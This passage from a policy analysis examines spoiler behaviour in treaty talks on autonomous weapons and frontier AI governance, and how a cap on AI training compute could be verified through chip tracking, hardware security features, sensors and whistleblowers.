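Russia also seems to show another sign of a spoiler, which is raising its demands as the other side meets them. It rejected the word "negotiate" after the majority had already given up the promise of a protocol. But if its delegation had orders to refuse any negotiations, its demand never changed, and the majority took all night to meet it. In that case, the earlier concessions gained nothing from Russia, though they may have helped with the United States.

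The "spoiler" label fits the other states less well. Israel voted no and opposed binding rules at the conference, but the detailed accounts of the drafting are about Russia and the United States, so "open opponent" is a fairer description of Israel on present evidence. Britain looks like a hold-out that prefers voluntary rules, if the EU diplomats described its position correctly. France and Germany were looking for wording that the military powers might accept. China can wait without blocking the talks itself, because other governments are already doing so.

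### A treaty made elsewhere

The General Assembly decides by vote, and Russia can hardly object to that in principle, since its own cybercrime treaty began with a vote there. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. A resolution on autonomous weapons would not bind anyone by itself, so the Assembly would have to set up negotiations and countries would have to ratify the result. The 163 countries that voted in favor in October supported talks inside the CCW, so a majority for negotiations under the Assembly is not guaranteed. Some may not want to leave a forum that includes the main military powers.

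The other option is for willing countries to write a treaty on their own. In den Bosch had told Le Poidevin in March that some countries might try this if there was no agreement in November. Two days before the conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process". After the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for a binding treaty, and Løvold wrote that serious governments would now have to look outside the CCW.

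The bans on landmines and cluster munitions were both negotiated outside the CCW after talks within it produced weak results. In 1996 the CCW's parties restricted landmines without banning them. Canada then invited governments to write a ban, which 122 countries signed in December 1997. In 2006 the parties agreed only to more talks on cluster munitions, so Norway started a separate process that produced a ban in 2008. That treaty now has 112 parties, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). A soft mandate like the one from November therefore does not prevent an outside treaty if a government is willing to lead one.

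Supporters of a ban have also used the consensus rule. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a weaker CCW protocol on cluster munitions, but about 50 countries rejected it because they thought it would make the weapons acceptable again.

None of those three powers has joined either ban, but the bans have still had some effect. Members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, partly because of the political climate. The war in Ukraine showed the bans' limits. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied Ukraine with them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine ban, citing the threat from Russia.

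An outside treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be harder to uphold than the landmine ban. Many armies could do without landmines, but they expect autonomy to matter more every year, so members that border Russia would feel pressure to leave early. Violators would also be harder to shame. A mine in the ground proves that someone laid it, but an autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and its owner can always claim that a human approved the strike.

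Such a treaty could still bind its members' own armies and arms companies, and set the level of human control required. It could also oblige members to criminalize supplying these weapons to gangs and armed groups. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, warns that such groups can easily buy or build them. Members could restrict this supply without Russia or the United States, though the groups could still get parts and software from countries outside the treaty.

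Allies of the United States would need to know whether their soldiers could take part in operations that use American autonomous weapons. The cluster munitions ban lets members fight alongside countries that have not joined. This rule made it easier for NATO countries to sign, but it reduced the pressure on Washington to give up cluster munitions.

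## Refusal and rival institutions in frontier AI governance

Russia and the United States had a proposed treaty to block in Geneva, but on frontier AI, governments have mostly issued declarations, set up forums and promised to talk. Of the eight main initiatives between February 2025 and November 2026, none is known to limit how powerful a system anyone may train, or to let outsiders inspect a data centre. Critics accuse both the United States and China of bad faith, but there is not yet much of an agreement for either to spoil.

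### What governments have agreed so far

| Initiative | Who joined | What they agreed to | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | General principles | None |
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | 40 experts, appointed by 117 votes to 2 | A yearly report; no duties for states | None |
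| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | Cooperation on AI; specific duties unclear | Unclear |
| Call for control of frontier AI, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | A request for compulsory testing | None yet, but it suggests a body to verify compliance |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Talks, and a way to report incidents | None announced |
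| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | No common risk limits to check against |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by the American account | Human involvement in military decisions | None announced |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, 23 November 2026 | Nobody yet | A request for a global framework within a year | Proposes independent oversight |

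Britain started the series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 to build agreement on the dangers of the most advanced systems. France, the host in 2025, widened the agenda to investment and economic opportunity. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the leaked draft of the Paris declaration as vague and without firm commitments. He cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, environmental impact and the UN. Britain refused to sign because the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and neglected hard questions about national security. Observers widely guessed that the United States objected to something the text did include, its language on diversity and inclusion.

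The UN panel's job is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities and risks. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine abstained and objected to Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain asked the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. That seems wise given the OPCW's trouble with dissenting inspectors, and because a government that dislikes a future report could already cite Ukraine's complaint to challenge the report.

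China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the ceremony, so he evidently did not treat WAICO as a threat to the UN's work.

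The September call made the most far-reaching proposals. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the call asked companies to submit models to compulsory testing before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. It also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI passes agreed thresholds. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but those of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. Most frontier AI companies are based in countries that did not sign, so the signatories could not impose such testing by themselves.

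France did lead the Paris Call seven weeks later. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Two weeks later, Guterres asked all countries to agree on a framework, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

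### The understandings between Trump and Xi

The bilateral arrangement between the United States and China probably matters most. Officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi made the dialogue more formal later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

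*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described the deal in slightly different words. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is probably harmless, but "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, and under that definition an accident with a present-day model would not count as an incident.

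In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly which incidents a government must report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, wants prompt warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

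Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media commentary account, proposed in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The account said it had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations, but its proposals are not official policy.

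It is unclear whether the dialogue's next session, due in November, took place. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for the date and the attendees' rank, and the spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still had a caption saying the session was scheduled for November. Officials may have held it around the summit without announcing it, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced it.

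That conversation produced the understanding on military AI, which the public knows mainly from Bessent. He described it in a television interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and gave more than one version. The broadest was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrowest was that no major military operation should start without a human.

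If a general orders an offensive and drones then choose their own targets, the narrow version of the understanding is satisfied but the broad one may not be. The narrow version would constrain either army very little. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting binding rules on weapons that choose their own targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

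### The American case against UN oversight

Critics say the United States refuses oversight to keep its lead in AI. American officials have come close to saying so. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

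In its February 2026 statement to the General Assembly, the United States also gave a legal reason, calling the panel and a related UN dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The panel's members can only publish reports, so the complaint about regulation makes more sense as an objection to what the panel might lead to. The UN's climate science panel, for comparison, laid the groundwork for treaties that the United States later refused or left.

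McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, set out a fuller version of the case two weeks before the Paris summit. They first claim that the United States leads in AI and that other countries want treaties partly to hold it back. They also argue that people disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means even within one country, so governments with different values could hardly agree on it. A treaty that limits what AI systems may output could also conflict with the free speech protections of the American constitution.

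They also argue that AI agreements would be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for the rare, expensive and bulky components that nuclear weapons need, but checking an AI system might require access to its code and training data, which companies and governments would be unlikely to allow. Finally, they argue that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", so American restraint would only help rivals to catch up. They object to binding constraints but not to dialogue, and American policy since then has looked much like their recommendation.

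The arguments about values and free speech apply to treaties that try to define how AI should behave. They are much weaker against a limit on training compute or a duty to report accidents, because neither requires governments to agree on what an AI system should say. The argument about access is stronger, but how strong it is depends on how much inspectors can learn without seeing a company's code.

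"Never" is too strong. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons under American threats and Russian pressure, but hid others. China's emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas fell after enforcement. Neither case involved a technology as valuable as frontier AI, but both suggest that pressure and detection can change the behaviour of governments that McBride and Thierer would call illiberal.

Wanting to keep a lead does not make the United States a spoiler. It openly refused to support the UN panel, asking for a recorded vote, but let the panel begin work after losing. Its conduct before the Paris summit is more ambiguous, because it reportedly demanded changes to the declaration before rejecting it and may never have intended to sign. But the final text still called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, so the organisers had apparently not met all the American conditions. Nothing comparable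 to the American threats over the shipping plan seems to have come to light in these AI negotiations.

### China's case for governance, and the charge that it would cheat

China presents itself as the supporter of international rules. Xi told Trump in September that the two largest powers had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). China called its new dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

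At the UN, China asked the scientific panel to make "capacity-building" a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Uruguay, speaking for China and a large group of developing countries, asked for frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. These requests are mainly about who gets a say and who gets the technology, and they do not commit China to any limit on its own systems. China also did not join the September call for compulsory testing and a body that could verify compliance.

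Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay published by an American defence think tank, argue that China's support for AI arms control is a trap. They say China intends to cheat, because American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. They also say China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware that runs them, so it gains from anything that slows the leader.

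China has been compared with the Soviet Union and with Germany, which broke the Versailles Treaty's arms limits after the First World War. According to this comparison, other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act, and the Soviet Union complied so poorly that Washington often had to rely on a deceptive opponent to keep its word. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good example of this poor compliance. China would be an inside spoiler if it cheated in this way, even while wanting the treaty to stay in force.

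The second reason applies even if every country complies. Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of compute and the largest Chinese one uses 40. A common ceiling of 100 would hold the United States at its current level and let China more than double its largest run without breaking the treaty. A treaty that froze each country at its present level would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. An honest Chinese government could therefore support the common ceiling and reject the freeze, so its preference for a treaty that helps it catch up is very little evidence of whether it would comply.

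China's record is mixed. Dodge and Hochberg accuse it of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their burdens. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in roughly four cases. Those attacks are better evidence of espionage, which most powers practise, than of treaty-breaking. A more relevant example is the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, which American officials later accused China of breaking.

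McBride and Thierer mention that China refused to sign a non-binding blueprint on the responsible military use of AI, which counts against the theory. A government that signs agreements because it plans to ignore them would have had little reason to refuse this one. China may have worried about its reputation or disliked the hosts, but the refusal suggests that it does not treat its signature as worthless.

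Dodge and Hochberg also give their own side too much credit when they write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" during the Cold War and after. The United States was running secret biodefence projects of questionable legality when it rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001. Courts and a free press probably make cheating harder for a democracy, but they are slow to check classified programmes.

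The essay's case depends most on its claim that nobody can verify a limit on AI. One model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, and an inspector counting equipment could not tell these uses apart. The essay argues that computing hours, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. It therefore recommends that the United States and its allies deny China the inputs to AI, including advanced chips, the machines that make them and cloud computing.

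These positions are partly in tension, because a government that can track chips well enough to keep them from China could use some of the same records to check a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg concede that present export controls leak, citing three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought the chips through cloud services. The tension is only partial because export controls work on American and allied companies, whereas inspectors would need China's consent to visit a Chinese data centre. But if chips are a choke point, limits on AI are easier to check than the essay says.

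### Competition between forums

Dodge and Hochberg describe WAICO as a "parallel-institution play", designed to challenge the British and American institutes that test advanced models and to create "a structure in which Beijing sets the rules". They disclose that an AI model largely wrote this part of their essay, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them. The wider worry is that states will join whichever body has the weakest requirements and then claim to be responsible members of an AI agreement.

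A state that chooses WAICO over the Paris Call or the September call avoids very little for now, because the Paris Call leaves testing to the signatories' judgement and the September call is only a request for rules. The charge would become serious if one group made outside testing compulsory and another offered its members the same chips, investment and markets without that requirement. A company could then move its training to a member of the laxer group, much as shipowners register their ships in countries with light regulation.

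China replies that existing arrangements leave most countries out. This argument has some force, since developing countries also had little part in writing the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and many of them later supported Russia's alternative. Dodge and Hochberg answer that spreading the technology is dangerous. They point to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, which occasionally supplied weapons programmes with material and trained staff. So China's main offer to poorer countries is help in building their own AI, which is also what its critics most fear. Help with translation software or medical diagnosis carries much less of this risk than help with training frontier models.

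Western governments compete over forums too. France stayed out of the September call and then led its own. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that month that he wanted to broker a global agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies, though Britain had signed neither the Paris declaration nor the September call. Nobody seriously suspects either country of using these proposals to prevent oversight. China should probably get the same benefit of the doubt until WAICO's rules show whether they are meant to add to other agreements or replace them.

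Parallel bodies can also work. The two UN groups on cyber norms set up in 2018 both reached consensus in 2021. But competition between bodies makes sabotage easier to disguise, because a government can say it is blocking one agreement to support a better one elsewhere.

### What would show intent

Conduct is good evidence of spoiling only if a spoiler would be much more likely to engage in it than a hold-out would. A standard rule of probability makes this precise:

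odds afterwards = odds before × P(conduct if a spoiler) ÷ P(conduct if a hold-out)

If an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state wants an agreement to fail and an 80 percent chance that it is a hold-out, the odds that it wants failure are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. All figures here are invented.

| Conduct | Chance if a spoiler | Chance if a hold-out | Chance afterwards that it is a spoiler |
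|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to sign | 0.6 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Founds a rival body | 0.4 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Threatens countries that plan to join | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% |

In this example, declining to sign slightly lowers the estimated probability that the state is a spoiler, because some spoilers would rather sign and cheat. Founding a rival body barely changes that probability. Threatening other countries to keep them out raises it a great deal, because a state that only wants to stay out itself gains little from doing so.

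The strongest evidence that the United States was acting as a spoiler would be pressure on other governments to abandon the September call, for instance by making access to American chips conditional on doing so. Chip controls alone are not enough to show this. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the controls and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. This was unfriendly, but it broke no AI agreement between the two countries, and the United States had ample reason to do it whether or not it wanted the dialogue to succeed.

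For China, the equivalent would be offering countries loans or technology on condition that they reject other AI agreements, or hiding large training projects after accepting a limit on them. Internal documents or a defector could settle the question for either government, as they did for the Soviet Union, but such evidence usually arrives years late. A quicker test is to accept a government's stated conditions and see whether it signs. If the United States objects only to the UN as a forum, it should be willing to discuss the same safeguards elsewhere. If China wants only a fair part in writing the rules, it should accept inspections under rules it helped to write.

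The incident channel may provide the first real evidence of good or bad faith. Security researchers, journalists or company staff will sometimes reveal a serious accident in one country, and the other government will then know whether it was warned. Silence would not always mean bad faith, because a company may have hidden the accident from its own government. Repeated silence about incidents that officials demonstrably knew about would be much harder to excuse, but only if the two governments had already agreed on what they must report.

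## Detecting a hidden AI project

Unlike an incident channel, which relies on each government to report its own accidents, a limit on AI training would have to work even against a government that was hiding something. If a treaty capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, inspectors would have to check that a state's declared data centres stayed under the cap and that it had no undeclared ones. The second check is much harder, because no inspection can directly show that something does not exist.

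### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar detection problem in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and each visit was also a chance to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two governments never agreed on a number, and they had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required such visits.

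Neither number of visits, three or seven, came from seismology. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors pick sites at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three visits have a 3 percent chance of finding it and seven have a 7 percent chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 27 and 53 percent. Seven visits would have been clearly better at detecting a sustained programme, but even seven could not rule out a single test, so each government had to decide how much doubt it would accept.

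Opponents of the nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how well it would work in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that most favoured a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was disqualifying. A spoiler could do a lot of damage this way without lying. Daley expects the same argument over AI, where some objections will expose real defects and others will be attempts to kill the agreement.

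### How AI differs from nuclear material

Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures and have caught the few known attempts at serious cheating, while weaker earlier systems missed some. This record is encouraging, though it would not include violations that nobody discovered.

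AI training also requires thousands of advanced chips, which fill a large building and need a great deal of power and cooling. These clusters are visible but also do ordinary work, so Daley places them between missile silos, which satellites can count, and fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes were. Chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

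Two other differences favour a cheat. The amount of uranium in a bomb changes little from year to year, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Inspectors can also remove hidden uranium once they find it, but a finished model is a computer file, and they cannot be sure that nobody has copied it. They therefore have to detect the project during training, because later detection, as Daley points out, provides information but no warning.

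### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a state has reported its chips' work accurately, that the reported work is allowed, that declared data centres are not also doing unreported work, and that there are no large undeclared data centres. A rational cheat will target the weakest check, so the whole system is roughly as strong as that check.

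The paper then describes six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle perform all four checks on its own, so using several would provide backup. The layers are meant to detect projects that use thousands of chips over several months, and could miss smaller projects.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could establish | What exists | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data that a chip runs | That a model was trained as declared | Early versions from several chipmakers | Whether the features can withstand attack by a state |
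| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | That this traffic fits the declared work | Proposals and partial designs | Whether the analysis works, and whether both sides would trust the devices |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | That declared work accounts for nearly all chip time | Power meters, but no complete method | How large the margin of error would be |
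| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Potentially any violation | Working programmes in other fields | How many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Potentially any violation | Precedents in arms control | Whether staff can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | Potentially any violation | Existing agencies | Whether other governments would believe the findings |

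The chip layer would give inspectors the clearest view. Some chips already have "secure boot", which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of everything the chip computes. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an agreed program test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with the AI company Anthropic. If these features worked, they would answer much of Dodge and Hochberg's objection that an inspector who counts equipment cannot tell one use of a model from another.

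Current chips are probably not secure enough. Intel reports that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Designers often have to trade security against speed, and a flaw built into the hardware usually stays there. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both governments could examine them and engineers could add them to chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years. A network tap would copy a random sample of the data moving between chips, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work. Inspectors could also rerun random segments of a declared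 training run on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

Physical sensors help inspectors account for how chips are used. For illustration, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm how 6.9 million of those were used, 0.3 million remain unexplained. That is too little to hide a forbidden run of 2 million chip-hours within the month. But if the same gap recurs every month, it reaches 2.1 million after seven months, so inspectors would have to keep a running total and narrow the gap over time.

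Taps and meters cannot provide information about undeclared buildings. Baker and colleagues propose finding hidden data centres by having inspectors check the location and owner of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. The remaining layers rely on people and could start sooner. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at a site. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but a researcher with something to report would probably not say it in front of that government.

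Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its permission. Nuclear treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other from a distance and forbade either from interfering.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". That description is fair for the layers based on chips and sensors, but less so for the three that rely on people. A government that confines a secret to a small, loyal staff weakens the whistleblower programme, the interviews and much of the intelligence work at the same time.

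They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that a cheater could probably get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic. It finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts the initial cost of the equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre.

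### Making a violation slow

Verification can help even if it only makes a forbidden project much slower and more expensive. Scher and Thiergart's most promising example relies on the fact that chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips only answering users' questions. Engineers could restrict the connections between small groups of chips, so that a data centre could still serve its customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code.

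If such a limit slowed a forbidden run a hundredfold, for example, three months of training would take 25 years. Delay also gives inspectors more chances to find the project. If they had a 20 percent chance of discovering it each year (again an invented figure), a three-year project would escape discovery about half the time, and a ten-year project about a tenth of the time.

Inspectors can restrict only the chips they know about. A hidden project would be slow mainly because it had few chips, so its speed would depend largely on how many the state could hide.

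### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could follow every new chip to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production. The hardest part is finding the chips that companies have already sold.

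Koopmanschap and Barten infer from public records that between hundreds of thousands and millions of frontier AI chips have no known owner. They cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large, visible buildings.

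Some of the missing chips are in China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Criminal charges and press reports account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling. Research on tax evasion influenced that assumption, and Epoch AI said the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden within China, and the Chinese government could declare them if it signed an agreement, but other governments would have no complete sales record to check that declaration against.

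Counting chips becomes a less reliable check as algorithms improve. A hidden project might have only one thirty-second of the computing power it needs. If better algorithms halve that requirement every year, the project will have enough after five years without acquiring another chip. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think that no limit on computing power could prevent violations indefinitely. In their view, verification can provide time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread.

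A treaty could also restrict research into better algorithms, but this would be harder to verify. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed no more than a handful of chips to develop, and knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips and leaves more evidence. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could keep track of many of them. Tracking them would help less once AI systems do most of the research.

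A state might also divide a forbidden training run among many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, found that its own draft treaty had not dealt with this well enough. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such runs and a tighter definition of which groups of chips a state must register. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of cheating in this way and requires five times as many sites. Testing the draft for loopholes improved its text before any government had signed it.

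### Estimates of what a state could hide

No government has yet run a system like this, so published estimates come from models and judgement. The most specific estimates are for Plan A, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a state hiding the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

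The 98.5 percent figure depends on governments being able to use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Outside researchers cannot see these records, which may explain why the figure is so much higher than the share Epoch AI has traced. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, but they are summarising the same plan, so their figure is not independent support.

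The figure of more than a decade rests on the assumptions that computing power largely determines the speed of progress and that the hidden project could not copy better algorithms from the legal ones. Both could be wrong. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips is also twice the 1.5 percent share that Plan A expects a state to hide. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary data centres that inspectors could find, but the comparison suggests that Plan A's estimate is not especially cautious.

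MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that a state could keep a widely distributed training run secret, though it gives no probability. The run would need tens of thousands of small sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician might reveal the project, and an inspection of one site might lead inspectors to the others.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about the long run. They expect monitoring of known data centres and control of new chips to remain workable even if dangerous projects come to need much less computing power. But they think finding hidden chips will become intractable, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are far more of them to search. They also find that existing proposals focus most on monitoring known data centres and less on hidden ones.

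These views are compatible. A state probably could not hide a project on today's frontier scale for long if governments had full access to chip sales records, but its chances would improve each year as the size of the project it needed shrank. None of these works estimates the probability that inspectors would find a covert project within a given time, which is the number a government would most want when deciding whether to sign.

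### How much an alarm proves

Even a good detection system will sometimes flag an honest state. For illustration, suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of cheating, and the system raises an alarm for 80 percent of cheats and 10 percent of honest states. Among 1,000 such states, it would flag 40 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 honest states, so about 30 percent of its alarms would be correct.

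Suppose a spoiler plants or forges evidence against honest states, which raises the rate of false alarms to 30 percent. The system still catches 40 cheats but now also accuses 285 honest states, so the chance that an alarm is right falls to about 12 percent. A cheating state would benefit from this even if nobody believed any particular forgery, because a genuine alarm about its own conduct would carry less weight.

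Independent sources can restore confidence. Suppose a spoiler has tampered with chip records, which then trigger the first alarm. Power readings and a whistleblower's documents then separately point to the same state. Each of these two sources has the original detection rate of 80 percent and false alarm rate of 10 percent.

| Evidence so far | Chance that the state is cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
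| One alarm from a reliable source | 30% |
| One alarm from the source that the spoiler tampered with | 12% |
| The same, plus one reliable source | 53% |
| The same, plus two reliable sources | 90% |

Corroboration between sources works only if they can't be wrong for the same reason. If two intelligence agencies both relied on the same forged document, the second agency's report adds nothing. That is a reason to have separate laboratories analyse separate evidence, as the OPCW did in its Douma investigation.

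Requiring more confirmation also means missing more cheats. If three sources each independently detect 80 percent of cheats and governments act only when all three agree, they will act against just 51 percent. It might be better to let one alarm trigger an inspection but require several sources to agree before imposing a penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence that starts with requests for clarification, then moves to closer investigation and then to temporary shutdowns or partial penalties.

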